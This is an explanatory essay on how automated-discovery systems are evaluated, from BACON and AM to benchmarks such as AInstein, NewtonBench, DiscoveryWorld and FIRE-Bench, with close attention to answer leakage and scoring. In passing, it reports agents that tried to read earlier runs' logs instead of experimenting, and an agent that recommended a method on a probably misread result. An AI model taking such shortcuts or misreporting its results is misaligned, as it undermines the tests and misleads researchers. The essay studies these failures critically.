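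The researchers who reconstructed BACON.6 were also unable to confirm its developers' claim that it resists noise. Without noise, their reconstruction produced a formula close to one of Ramanujan's about shared birthdays. With only 0.5% noise, the main coefficient fell from 1.252 to 0.968, and another changed from 0.086 to −2.904. They suspect that the program was fitting the noise.

Schaffer found that the original demonstrations depended on a similar choice of settings. BACON counts a column as constant if no value differs from the average by more than a chosen percentage. Its developers set that tolerance separately for each of three real data sets, and each time it was just high enough for the program to find the historical law. BACON needs almost no tolerance to find Kepler's law, but one of the quantities it had to treat as constant in Ohm's data varied by up to 14.1%. It would therefore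 find Ohm's law with a tolerance of 15% but not with 7.5%.

To test BACON without this help, Schaffer rebuilt its basic method and fixed the tolerances before collecting 100 new cases from early twentieth-century issues of the *Physical Review*. In each case, a physicist had published a table of two quantities and proposed a formula to connect them. With a tolerance of 30%, the program found the physicist's formula in 33 cases, a different one in about 31, and none in the rest. Stricter tolerances reduced both right and wrong answers. The program's more complicated formulas, of the kind it had found in Ohm's data, were wrong about three times as often as they were right.

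Some of the "wrong" answers may have been patterns that the physicists missed, though Schaffer thought this unlikely because the physicists knew much more about their subjects. The result is evidence against both sides of the dispute. BACON can sometimes find a real law in data that nobody selected for it, so its success with Kepler's law didn't come only from how the data was presented. But these physicists had already made the task easier by choosing the two relevant columns, and the program still missed their formula two times out of three.

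Schaffer then removed the part of BACON that its developers had emphasised most, the step-by-step search for new combinations. A program that just tried a few common formulas and judged them by BACON's tolerance rule did as well as a version of BACON restricted to simple laws. Another program that judged the fit more carefully did better than either, but succeeded in only about a third of the cases. The physicists had mostly proposed the same few kinds of formula, so there was little to search through. The hard part was deciding whether a good fit reflected a real law, and in the Kepler demonstration BACON's developers already knew that it did.

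## Did AM's mathematics come from its rules or from its programming language?

AM, usually known as the Automated Mathematician, is a program that Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford in the mid-1970s. Unlike BACON, it received no table of data and no problem to solve, so nobody could complain that people had done the hard part by preparing the data. It started with simple ideas about sets, and its best run reached numbers, primes and Goldbach's conjecture. But Lenat had written AM's rules and chosen the language it used to express concepts, and in the 1980s he gave that language much of the credit.

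### How AM chose its next task

The 115 starting concepts in Lenat's thesis, *AM* (1976), included sets, lists, equality, and operations such as joining two sets. Lenat meant them to be roughly the concepts a four-year-old has, so they included no numbers and no notion of proof. Each concept was a form with about 25 blanks for such things as its definition, examples and worth, and most of the blanks were empty.

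AM used about 250 rules of thumb to fill in the blanks, decide when to create a concept and choose what to try next. For instance, if AM ran a test on many items and fewer than one passed for every twenty that failed, one rule had AM consider loosening the test, because "a slightly less restrictive concept might be more interesting".

These proposals went onto a list called the agenda, and AM took whichever had the highest priority:

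Priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1000 × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

Each R is the strength of one reason for the task, and A, F and C are the values of the action, the blank and the concept. All of them run from 0 to 1,000, and the part before the multiplication sign can't exceed 1. Suppose AM has four reasons, with strengths of 200, 300, 200 and 500, to check its examples of primes. They combine to 0.648. If checking has a value of 100, examples 700 and primes 800, the bracket comes to 630 and the priority is 408, so AM would allow the task about 41 seconds. Lenat made the formula up as a first guess and kept it because it worked.

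### From equality to Goldbach's conjecture

AM stored each definition as a short program in Lisp, a language that uses lists for both programs and data, and it made many of its new concepts by editing these programs. The path to numbers began when AM tested random pairs of objects for equality and almost none passed, so it looked for a looser test. In Lisp, two lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rest of the lists are equal, and the program checks the rest by running itself again. Deleting the first condition leaves a program that steps through both lists without comparing items and returns "true" if they run out together, so it tests whether the lists have the same length. Deleting the second condition leaves a test of whether the lists start with the same item. AM defined both, along with some useless variants.

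AM then used a starting concept called Canonize, which looks for a standard form that two things share whenever they pass the looser test. AM found one by replacing every item with the symbol T, so any collection of three things became T, T, T. A user renamed these collections of Ts "Numbers".

Merging two collections of Ts adds them. To multiply 3 by 4, AM replaced each of three Ts with a collection of four and merged the three collections. It then ran multiplication backwards to list the ways of writing a number as a product. For 12, these are 12 itself, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3. AM got the concept of divisors by merging the factors from all these products.

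Next AM grouped numbers by how many divisors they have. Only 1 has a single divisor, so AM lowered the worth of that group. The numbers with exactly two are the primes. Every number AM found with three divisors was the square of a prime, so it raised the worth of the primes. AM found only one way to write each number it tried as a product of primes, a pattern known as the unique factorisation theorem. It also ran addition backwards, and for even numbers it always found a sum made only of primes. The user named this result Goldbach's conjecture, after the claim from 1742 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

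In another run, AM explored numbers with unusually many divisors. For example, 12 has six, and no smaller number has more than four. Lenat thought this was a waste of time until AM found a pattern in their prime factors. He worked out a theory of these numbers by hand, then learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined them in 1915. This is better evidence of ability than finding the primes, because Lenat couldn't have written rules to reach a result he didn't know. It also suggests that AM's rules for finding primes had some general use.

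AM defined about 200 concepts. Lenat judged about 130 of them acceptable, including some two dozen significant ones, and called the rest "real losers". The program ran out of memory after about an hour of computing, but the quality of its work had already declined. As its concepts moved further from sets, fewer of its rules suited them, and it had to apply rules about objects in general to numbers. It couldn't write good new rules. It defined exponentiation but found nothing interesting about it, and it never reached fractions.

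### The program and its description

Lenat presented AM as a set of general rules plus a loop that carried out the top task on the agenda. "This is the whole control structure!" he wrote. In an article titled *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that the program performed impressively but its techniques were obscure. Some of the rules were woven into larger pieces of code rather than written separately. Others relied on undefined phrases such as "structurally similar", so much of AM's performance might have depended on the code that decided what counted as similar. One rule raised the priority of anything the user had recently mentioned.

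The published run also has gaps. Lenat writes that AM "received no help from the user", but the list of tasks shows that the user supplied methods for computing square roots, factors and divisors. This help was modest, since AM had already defined these concepts and found some examples, but it makes the run harder to follow. In Lenat's description, the products that AM listed contain only numbers greater than 1, so merging their factors would never give 1 as a divisor, and a prime would have one divisor instead of two. Yet AM's later groups count 1 as a divisor. Perhaps the user's method added it, or the description leaves out a step.

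Goldbach's conjecture has a similar problem. The task list doesn't limit the sums to two numbers, and without that limit the result is trivial, because every even number is a sum of 2s. A footnote mentions sums of two primes, so the program may well have had the limit, but a reader can't confirm that from the list.

Lenat may also have written parts of AM with particular discoveries in mind. He opens his thesis by working backwards from the primes to a rule that would produce them, and suggests collecting rules by analysing many discoveries this way. Canonize looks especially convenient. A four-year-old would hardly have this concept, and the published run uses it once, when AM needs it to get numbers. When Lenat removed equality from the starting concepts, AM never found numbers by another route, though with equality it found multiplication in four different ways.

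Lenat warned that a rule good for only one discovery would simply encode that discovery, and that an author might unconsciously put their own knowledge into the rules.

He conceded many of the critics' details. The thesis listed more than 240 rules, but AM implemented them in about 150 separate pieces of code, some of them very large. He maintained, however, that the loop was as simple as he had described and that the complications were in the rules. He said that what he had called "hacks" were knowledge about writing Lisp and contained nothing specific to mathematics. He added that a fundamental source of AM's power was its ability to write and test tiny Lisp programs, which the thesis had given much less prominence than the rules.

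### Why small edits to Lisp worked

Lenat developed this explanation with the computer scientist John Seely Brown in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). John McCarthy based Lisp on mathematical ideas about functions and recursion (defining something in terms of itself), so a short Lisp program for one mathematical concept is often only a small edit away from a program for another. For example, the definition of equality has two main conditions, and deleting either one leaves a sensible concept. If the same test had been written as a page of instructions for moving data around a computer's memory, deleting a line would usually have broken it.

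If many short Lisp programs can be read as mathematics, a system that produced enough of them would generate some respectable concepts even if its rules guided the search poorly, and a person could then pick those concepts out of the output and name them. AM's success is therefore weaker evidence that its rules were good than it first appears.

Lenat and Brown still credit the rules with steering AM towards fruitful topics and evaluating what it found. They also treat the fit between Lisp and mathematics as a discovery, since it suggests that a program could do well in other fields given a language that suited them. This is a reasonable defence of AM as research, but it makes AM weaker evidence that a few hundred rules of thumb are enough to do mathematics. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich noticed that Lenat had credited AM's power first to its rules and then to its representation. Dietterich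 called the program a "methodological failure" because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to understand its successes and failures.

Experiments in Lenat's thesis show that AM's choice of tasks greatly affected its speed. When he gave all the starting concepts the same initial worth, AM made mostly the same major discoveries but took about three times as long. Choosing at random from the top 20 tasks also slowed it by a factor of about three. When he equalised the starting worths, kept every proposal on the agenda however poor, and chose among them at random, AM was at least a hundred times slower.

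But rules had proposed all of those tasks, so the experiments can't show what Lisp would have produced without them. Lenat couldn't just delete the rules, because AM would then have had nothing to do. He suggested rewriting AM so that one part made every legal change to a concept and the rules only filtered the results. Switching off the rules in that version and counting how many good concepts still appeared would be the most direct test of whether the mathematics came from the rules or from Lisp.

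The thesis also describes a test in geometry. Lenat added basic concepts such as points, lines and triangles, but no new rules, and AM went on to define similar and congruent triangles. This counts against the idea that AM's rules worked only for numbers, though Lenat again chose the concepts and wrote their definitions in Lisp.

### Eurisko and the space fleets

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, was meant to fix AM's main weakness by discovering new rules as well as new concepts. Editing rules the way AM had edited definitions proved much harder than Lenat had expected, because AM's rules were big lumps of Lisp code and small changes usually ruined them. *EURISKO* (1983) describes a new language that split each rule into many small parts, so that a small change would usually produce another meaningful rule. AM's definitions had a similar property "fortuitously", as Lenat put it, but he had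 to design it into Eurisko's rules. The difficulty supports the explanation that he and Brown gave for AM, because similar edits did far worse where Lisp didn't fit the subject.

Eurisko worked in eight areas, including set theory, computer chip design and naval fleet design. The fleets were for Traveller, a science-fiction game whose players design squadrons of spaceships on a fixed budget. In 1981 a fleet designed with Eurisko easily won the game's national tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and a Eurisko fleet won again the following year.

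These wins are a different kind of evidence from AM's rediscoveries, because there was no known winning fleet for Eurisko to match and its opponents were trying to beat it. The journalist George Johnson reports that Lenat had never played Traveller by hand, so he wasn't passing on an expert player's knowledge. But he did steer the search by going through Eurisko's results about twice a day, removing rules he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. Lenat put the credit for the win at about 60% his own and 40% Eurisko's, and thought that neither could have won alone. The tournament showed that the fleet was good, but not how much of its design came from Eurisko.

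### What outsiders would need to see

In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat ranks learning programs by their "degree of human guidance or forethought". The two are worth separating. Guidance is what people do during a run, such as supplying methods or deleting rules, and a complete log would record all of it. The log should also keep the program's output as it was before anyone renamed it, so that readers can check whether the result labeled "Goldbach's conjecture" matches that conjecture.

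Forethought is harder to see because it happens before the run. Outsiders would need the code, and ideally a history of when and why its author added each rule. Lenat mentions that he added some of AM's rules to correct specific problems. A rule he added after watching AM miss a discovery is much weaker evidence of AM's general ability than one that was already there.

They would also need to know how many runs there were. Lenat calls the published run "perhaps the best overall", and says that AM made its very best discoveries in other runs. The project used about 500 hours of processor time, and a run took about one hour. Much of that time presumably went to debugging, but the rest could have been enough for many runs.

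Some of Lenat's colleagues wanted more detail at the time. In a note about a paper on heuristics, Bobrow (1981) told Lenat that it read like a funding proposal, with so much advertising that the exact results were obscure. But Lenat was unusually open about AM's failures in his thesis, and even listed the four files to copy for readers who wanted to "steal" the program. He guarded Eurisko's code more closely, and later said he had kept no copy of either program.

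In the 1980s, a researcher at MIT reimplemented Lenat's approach in a program called Cyrano, which made explicit what forming each concept depended on. A reconstruction like this can show that the general method works, but not what the original code did.

The original code turned up in November 2023, as a programmer known as White_Flame (2023) describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. The files were in a public archive of Stanford's old computer system, which had kept them behind a password until Lenat's death a few months earlier. Another user has since run Eurisko "with almost no changes". The missing steps can now be checked, but working out which rules were written for which discoveries is much harder than running the program. One of AM's main files is also much newer than the others, so anyone repeating the 1976 run would first have to establish which version of the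 program produced it.

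## Can a known answer be kept from a model that has read about it?

Outsiders can read AM's code to look for what Lenat put into the program. Nobody can do the same for a language model, because its training text is too large to read and training leaves no list of what the model learned. Testers can still hide a particular answer fairly well by using unpublished results or laws they made up. It is much harder to hide the pieces from which the model could assemble the answer.

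### How an answer gets in

The training text of a model tested on the U-shaped curve may include the 2023 paper or a later paper that cites it. Testers can choose results published after the model's knowledge cutoff, but researchers often circulate their work long before publishing it. *AInstein* uses papers from a 2025 conference and models with earlier cutoffs, but its limitations section says some of the papers may already have been public when the models' training text ended. Wang and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing agents' scores on papers from before and after the cutoff. A more drastic remedy is to train a historical model, using only text written before a chosen date.

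An agent with web search can look up a known answer even if the answer wasn't in its training data. Testers can block the source paper, but blog posts, code and later articles may repeat its conclusion. Turning off search prevents this, but it also removes a tool that any real researcher would use.

The wording of the question can also reveal part of the answer, and an experiment in *AInstein* suggests how much this can help. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote research plans and revised them after criticism, and a judge marked each plan against a list of expert criteria. Scores rose by 23–26% when the writer and the critic could see the list, but by only 2–4% when they had to work out for themselves what a good plan needed. A tester who writes a question while looking at the criteria can easily reveal some of them in the wording.

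Finally, the materials a tester provides can reveal the answer. If the *Lost in the Middle* data comes in folders sorted by the position of the answer passage, the agent has most of the experimental design before it starts. The same can happen with trained models. An agent may remember the published circuit of the network it has to study, and a model with a planted flaw may come with training files that mention the flaw.

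Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, describe early runs in which agents that could see the logs of previous attempts tried to read them instead of running new experiments. Rowstron and Chadha don't call this cheating, because old logs are relevant evidence for the problem the agents had to solve. But one run could then use another's discoveries, so they isolated the runs from each other.

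### Co-Scientist and the stolen tails

The best-known attempt to test an AI system on an unpublished answer involves Google's Co-Scientist, a team of agents that proposes hypotheses, criticises them and ranks them in a tournament. In 2024 José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave it a question whose answer his group had found but not yet published.

The group studies pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria with the help of phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell with DNA inside and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A given tail usually fits only one species or strain, so DNA that travels this way should stay within a narrow range of hosts. But the group had found nearly identical copies of some pieces, called cf-PICIs, in different species, one of them in seven. Cf-PICIs make their own shells but have to get their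 tails from phages, so the group didn't know how they had spread so widely.

He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) give the group's answer in *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*. Bacteria release tailless cf-PICI shells. Outside the cell, these shells attach to spare tails from the phages of various species, and the tail determines which bacteria a shell can enter. To test this, the team mixed tailless shells from one bacterial species with tails from phages of another and checked which bacteria the DNA entered.

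Co-Scientist returned five explanations in two days. Its top-ranked explanation was that cf-PICIs use the tails of diverse phages to widen their host range. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

Google presents this as an independent discovery. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) says that the system had "only minimal background information" and that its hypothesis precisely matched the group's main finding. A news article, *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, is more sceptical. In 2023 the group had published a paper about how this family of DNA "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature", and Co-Scientist received that paper. At the time, the researchers thought that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting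 the same cell. The remaining step was to drop this restriction, and the article suggests that Co-Scientist may have done so simply by overlooking it. Penadés told the reporter that "everything was already published, but in different bits" and that the system had put the bits together.

The two accounts are compatible. Co-Scientist can't have remembered or looked up the final answer, because it was secret. But much of the reasoning behind it was public, so Co-Scientist had a large part of the answer, which is also answer leakage. The background included the 2023 paper, so it is odd to call it "minimal".

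The success is still some evidence that the system can make discoveries. Most discoveries combine published findings, and Penadés's group had the same clue, since they wrote the paper containing it. Penadés also tried other AI systems then on the market. None found the answer, and some failed even when he gave them the paper describing the answer. These failures are rough evidence that an incapable system would not easily pass the test, though the other systems may have had weaker search tools or less time.

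A bigger difference from real research is that someone who knew the answer set the question. Penadés explains in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that his team decided to give the system questions they "had already explored". So they knew this question had a good answer. Scientists facing an open question don't know this, and they can't be sure which earlier papers matter.

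Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) compares Co-Scientist's two days with most of a decade of work by Penadés's group. This difference in speed is also easy to misread, because the group spent those years on experiments as well as ideas, and some of its earlier findings became Co-Scientist's background reading. According to He and colleagues, the hypothesis about tails came after a survey had found cf-PICIs in many species, and it led them to run the experiments. Co-Scientist proposed the hypothesis but didn't test it. An early suggestion might have saved the group a good deal of time, but the researchers would still have had to do the laboratory work.

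Co-Scientist's other suggestions may be better evidence that it can make discoveries. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, report that some of the top five hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories. The blogger thinkmicrobe, in *ay ay ay ai*, quotes a remark that the group had never thought of one of the hypotheses and is now working on it. Nobody had an answer that could have leaked, so if the experiments support that hypothesis, Co-Scientist will have contributed to a new discovery.

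### Right answers that don't match

If Co-Scientist had ranked a different true explanation first, the test would have counted that as a failure. *AInstein* gives an idea of how often this might happen in machine learning. One language model turns the summary of a published paper into a problem statement without the solution. Another model proposes a solution without web search and revises it until two critics accept it. A judge then decides whether the proposal is feasible and complete, and whether it takes the same approach as the published paper.

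The problems came from 1,214 papers accepted at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. GPT-OSS-120B did best of the three open models tested, with a success rate of 74% and a rediscovery rate of 19%. If only rediscoveries had counted, it would have failed about four problems in five, although the judge rated most of those as solved.

The success rate is much less reliable than the rediscovery rate. With a different language model as judge, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate rose to 84%, and that of a smaller model, Mistral-24B, rose from 35% to 50%, while the rediscovery rates barely changed. No one implemented any of the solutions, so "success" means that a proposal looked sound on paper. The success rate therefore relies on opinion, which testers use known answers to avoid.

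Twenty human researchers also compared models' solutions with published ones on problems from the 2026 conference, without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred the models' solutions 73.5% of the time on whether they solved the problem and 65.2% of the time on originality. But the experts often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.24 overall and only 0.16 on whether a solution solved the problem, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

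The low rediscovery rate in *AInstein* shows that the models mostly didn't reproduce these particular papers, but they may have been recalling others. The paper therefore goes too far when it interprets high success with low rediscovery as evidence of "genuine problem-solving" rather than recall. One problem, for example, was to make a certain kind of network report its confidence accurately. The published solution borrowed ideas from models of the brain, whereas both language models suggested statistical methods. Those methods might work well, and choosing them takes some skill, but they came from the literature.

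On another problem, speeding up AI agents, the published paper borrowed a technique from computer processors, which start on likely next steps before it is clear that those steps will be needed. The language models instead suggested storing earlier results and compiling the code more efficiently. *AInstein* concludes that models do well within familiar methods and struggle to carry an idea from one field to another. That conclusion is based on three open models, at least one with a training cutoff of mid-2024, and much stronger models now exist.

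Even a match can be hard to interpret. In one problem, the task was to design a memory system for hierarchical data, and two models independently proposed the published idea of using hyperbolic geometry, in which space expands quickly enough to fit a branching tree. Researchers had been using hyperbolic geometry for hierarchical data for years, so the word "hierarchical" was a strong hint, though *AInstein* treats the match as a non-trivial rediscovery.

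### Disguised equations and altered laws

Testers can prevent a model from recalling the answer by inventing one. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses both disguised and invented formulas in a set of 239 problems in which a system has to find the formula behind some data. In 111 of the problems, the answer is a known physics formula rearranged into a less familiar form. For example, the usual formula for kinetic energy, E = ½mv², could be rearranged to give the mass, m = 2E/v². In the other 128, the formula combines standard terms from a scientific field with invented ones.

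The best system in the original tests recovered 31.5% of the rearranged formulas. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. Rearranging a formula is also a fairly weak disguise, because a model that remembers the usual form and can do algebra still has an advantage. It can't get the invented terms from memory.

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changes the laws of physics that the agent has to find, in 324 tasks across 12 areas of physics. For example, gravity might weaken with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. Remembering real physics can still help, but an agent that recites Newton's law will get the wrong answer. The agent also has to collect its own data by choosing the settings for simulated experiments.

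The strongest models of 2025 found many of the altered laws in simple settings. They did much worse when the law was part of a more complicated system, and even slight measurement noise hurt their performance, as it had BACON's. The stronger models sometimes did worse when they could run code, because they settled too early on a formula that fitted fairly well.

In Huang and colleagues' 2026 test, the closest thing to a later result, GPT-6 recovered 42% of the altered laws. The tasks differ too much from those in *LLM-SRBench* and *NewtonBench* for a comparison to measure progress, but the result shows that a current model can often find a law it can't have read.

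### Planet X and five other worlds

DiscoveryWorld, which the research institute Ai2 released in 2024, tests whether an agent can carry out a whole investigation, not just find a formula. The agent works in a simulated space colony on "Planet X". In one task it has to find the cause of an outbreak of illness, and in another it has to work out the mathematical relationship that governs a quantum reactor. There are 120 tasks on eight topics at three levels of difficulty, and some take hundreds of actions. The data, solution and layout change between versions of a task. The score covers whether the agent completed the task, followed a scientific process and understood what it had found, so a lucky guess doesn't earn full marks.

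Ai2's *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery* (2026) reports that some of the best systems completed about 20% of the harder tasks, compared with about 70% for scientists with advanced degrees. Since even these scientists failed about 30% of the tasks, a system's failure on one task means little, but failing about 80% of them is a real weakness.

The 20% figure is probably out of date. Ai2 doesn't name the models, and Peter Jansen, who led the project, was referring in April 2026 to the best systems of a year earlier. He doubted that newer ones would be much better, but scores on ScienceWorld, an easier Ai2 test, give some reason to disagree. ScienceWorld has agents do school experiments, such as measuring the boiling point of an unknown substance, and the best scores rose from below 10% in 2022 to the low 80s by early 2025.

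Rowstron and Chadha, at the British government research funding agency ARIA, ran a newer experiment of this kind. They built five virtual worlds, based loosely on physics, chemistry, ecology, genetics and cause and effect. Each world has three to six fictitious instruments and about five rules, which they chose to be unlike those on Earth. Their agent system, Albert, has several roles, including proposing hypotheses, choosing which to test and running the experiments. Albert runs for up to 24 hours, stopping earlier if it judges its theory complete.

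By June 2026, GPT-5.5 had found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. Gemini 3.5 Flash had found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in any one of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, so GPT-5.5 found at most about 18 of roughly 25 rules in total. Some rules were not found by any model. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, so newer models may well do better.

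These scores are generous in two ways. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. They also didn't subtract marks for false rules, so a model that reported three real rules and two false ones would score the same as one that reported only the three real rules. They acknowledge this and want to penalise false claims in future. The number of false rules would matter at least as much as the number of real ones to anyone deciding whether to believe an agent's reports.

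ARIA's other task shows how much a score can depend on the set-up. Albert had to design a material from 40 compounds using noisy measurements, and it was penalized for each experiment after the first 15. When Albert could write its own code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Some runs failed because the agent wrote programs too large for its computer. Rowstron and Chadha saw surprisingly little benefit from adding code or a memory of useful strategies. A low score may therefore reflect poor management of experiments and computing resources as much as a lack of ideas.

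### Familiar parts and a tidy answer

People design all these worlds and tend to build them from familiar parts. If the designers change only the exponent in a law of gravity, the agent can find the new law by searching among power laws, as BACON did with Kepler's third law.

The designers also choose the instruments, and so choose how the world is represented to the agent. A dial marked "charge" reveals that charge exists and is worth measuring, much as the column headings did for BACON. Albert can choose which experiments to run, but it can't decide that the existing instruments measure the wrong thing and build another. Its world also contains a short list of rules that somebody put there for it to find.

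Rowstron and Chadha accept much of this. They write that their worlds test "scientific search behaviour under controlled hidden rules" and not discovery in the real world. They argue that the agent still has to experiment, notice anomalies and reject attractive but false ideas, and say they designed the rules so that ordinary scientific intuition could mislead it. They are unsure whether models can invent new categories or go against accepted ideas, and they invite suggestions for experiments to find out. They also worry that worlds written with the help of language models may be easier for language models to solve.

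Ai2's defence is that an agent should be able to handle a simple world before anyone trusts it with a complicated one. As Jansen puts it, "If an agent flunks basic science, what hope does it have of curing cancer?" This is a good reason to take repeated failures seriously, unless an awkward interface caused them, but it doesn't help much in judging an agent that passes.

Outsiders can't easily check how unfamiliar ARIA's worlds are, because Rowstron and Chadha keep the details secret so that future models won't train on them. Anyone can inspect DiscoveryWorld, but that means later models may have read about its tasks. Changing the numbers and the layout prevents an agent from repeating an old answer, but the agent could still have learned which strategy works.

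Giving the same world to a simple program that tries common formulas, as Schaffer did with BACON's data, could test the objection about familiar parts. If that program did as well as the agent, the world would be too easy to reveal much about discovery. Rowstron and Chadha made a similar comparison for the materials task, using a conventional optimiser they built with knowledge of the problem. They report no such baseline or human scores for the five worlds with hidden rules, so it is hard to judge how impressive finding three of the five rules is.

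The objection about tidy answers is harder to address, because a program can mark a test only if it can recognise the right answer. The designers of an invented world know its rules, so they can tell when an agent proposes a wrong one. But nobody has written down a rule for deciding whether a model that scores better on an honesty test is actually more honest.

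## How well do research agents rediscover recent machine-learning findings?

Tests based on recent machine-learning papers fall between tests in invented worlds and work on open problems. Human researchers chose the questions and answered them by experiment, and an agent can repeat the work on a computer. In August 2025, the best agent scored 46.7 out of 100 on a set of 30 such papers. In October 2026, a team of newer agents recovered about 63% of the findings in three papers. Both figures depend on how much information the testers gave the agents and on whether the published paper is a reliable standard for grading.

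### From a paper to a question

To build FIRE-Bench, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 Pro turn each paper into a tree of questions. The broadest question, such as whether language models have social biases, is at the top. Narrower questions branch off it, and each branch ends in a specific experiment with a dataset, method and published result. The team picks an experiment behind one of the paper's main results and gives the agent the question one level above it.

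The agent also gets the data, the measure of success and the names of the models to study, but not the method or the conclusion. Wang and colleagues didn't block web access to the source papers, but they found no sign in the logs that an agent had looked one up.

Some of the questions reveal much of the finding. One is whether language models assume that people behave "more rationally than they actually do", and the source paper is titled *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*. The best agent averaged 77.8 on this task. The best average was 24.4 on a more neutral question about how fairly models divide resources between groups. The second task also needs a more complicated experiment, so the wording may explain only part of the gap.

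To mark an answer, GPT-5.2 splits both the agent's conclusion and the published result into single claims and looks for matches. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match the paper, and recall is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 formula penalises an agent for original findings, even when it has also found everything in the paper. Suppose a paper makes three claims. An agent that reports only those three gets an F1 of 100. If it also reports three true findings that the paper doesn't mention, its precision drops to 50% and its F1 to 67.

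As a check, people also split some of the agents' conclusions into claims by hand. Their lists agreed well with the program's, with an F1 of 0.89, but the matching looks too generous in one published example. In an answer about the U-shaped curve, the human annotator listed a slight recovery in accuracy at the last position, without which the curve would not be U-shaped. The program's list left this out, but the check counted it as the same claim as the program's advice to put important material first.

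### Scores and missing controls

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the highest average F1, 46.7, with Sonnet 4. OpenAI's Codex averaged 41.9 with GPT-5. OpenHands averaged 37.9 with GPT-5 and 31.9 with o4-mini. The tests cost less than a dollar per task on average.

As with Lost in the Middle, scores varied widely between runs on a task about how well models can tell a test from real use. Claude Code's three scores on that task averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect scores and a zero would give.

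Agents did worst when the experiment needed careful controls. OpenHands with GPT-5 averaged about 62 on tasks Wang and colleagues rated easy and about 27 on those they rated hard. The team traced most errors to planning and drawing conclusions, and fewer to the code.

Wang and colleagues' main example is a medical study, *Unmasking and Quantifying Racial Bias of Large Language Models in Medical Report Generation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 tended to predict higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients. Yang, Liu and colleagues removed every sign of race from a patient's notes and then added back one label at a time, so that only the label could explain a difference. Wang and colleagues report that the agents skipped the removal and added labels to notes that still contained other clues about race. Two of the four agents scored zero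 in every run, and none averaged more than 34.2.

However, a run in an appendix to the same paper doesn't fit this account. The agent reported that it had removed all racial cues from the notes of 100 patients and made five versions of each, identical except for the label. It found no significant differences in cost or length of stay. This result was weak evidence because the agent could read only 182 of the 500 responses, but the agent did design the control.

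The reference answer for this task also doesn't match the question, which was about costs and hospital stays. The answer quoted in the error analysis is about recommendations for expensive procedures and perceptions of patients, so an agent could have answered the question correctly without matching it. This makes the low scores on this task poor evidence that agents can't design controls, though the general drop on harder tasks still suggests a weakness.

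### Is a different answer a wrong answer?

Wang and colleagues checked whether they had marked down good ideas for differing from the paper. They sorted the claims that didn't match the paper and classed 4.5% to 10.9% of them, depending on the agent, as plausible alternatives. Most of the rest contradicted the paper or didn't address the question. About half of Claude Code's claims didn't match, so plausible alternatives made up about 5% of all its claims. Counting them all as correct would have raised its score by a few points at most.

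This is a reasonable answer to the worry about unusual methods, but it doesn't cover cases where the agent is right and the paper is wrong. The language model that first sorted the claims was given the published conclusion as "the correct conclusion" and told to find the agent's error, so it would probably classify a true claim that conflicts with the paper as a contradiction. Contradictions made up about two-thirds of the unmatched claims for two of the agents and about 71% for another. Nobody repeated the experiments to see how many of these claims were true.

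Many of them were probably false. One task was based on the paper *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. An agent reported that GPT-4o's score on school maths problems rose from 63% to 97% after two rounds of checking its own work, and recommended the method. But in the same experiment the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo started at 83%. A likely explanation for the stronger model starting 20 points behind is that the agent's program misread some of GPT-4o's first answers. A careful researcher would have looked into this before recommending anything. The paper was a useful check on the agent here, although the agent's own figures already gave reason to doubt the result.

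The team also looked for signs that agents remembered the papers. On medium-difficulty tasks, OpenHands with GPT-5 scored 44.5 on those from before the model's knowledge cutoff and 23.1 on those from after it. On hard tasks, it scored lower on those from before the cutoff (22.6) than on those from after it (31.0). Each of these averages covers only five to seven tasks, and only one easy task came from after the cutoff. The comparison would have revealed a very large advantage from memory but could easily have missed a moderate one.

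### Marking the evidence

*TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid depending on a single correct answer. Its 40 tasks come from studies in ten sciences, published between 2018 and 2024. The agent gets the data and a neutral goal, but not the original conclusions, expected values or method of analysis, and has to decide what to claim. A language model scores how well the agent has supported its claims, using 29 criteria such as whether it tested a simpler explanation. Agreement with the original study is worth at most 10 points out of 100, and a well-supported finding of no effect can score as well as a positive one.

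Four coding agents scored between 58.4 and 60.3, with no reliable difference between them. They earned about 80% of the points for keeping a clear trail from data to claim, but only 11–16% of the points for controls and 9–14% for showing that a result holds when the data or method changes. In one chemistry task, the data contain spikes that look like a new physical effect but might come from how someone filled in the gaps between measurements. An agent could check this by filling the gaps another way. The agents scored between 50.9 and 59.9 on this task.

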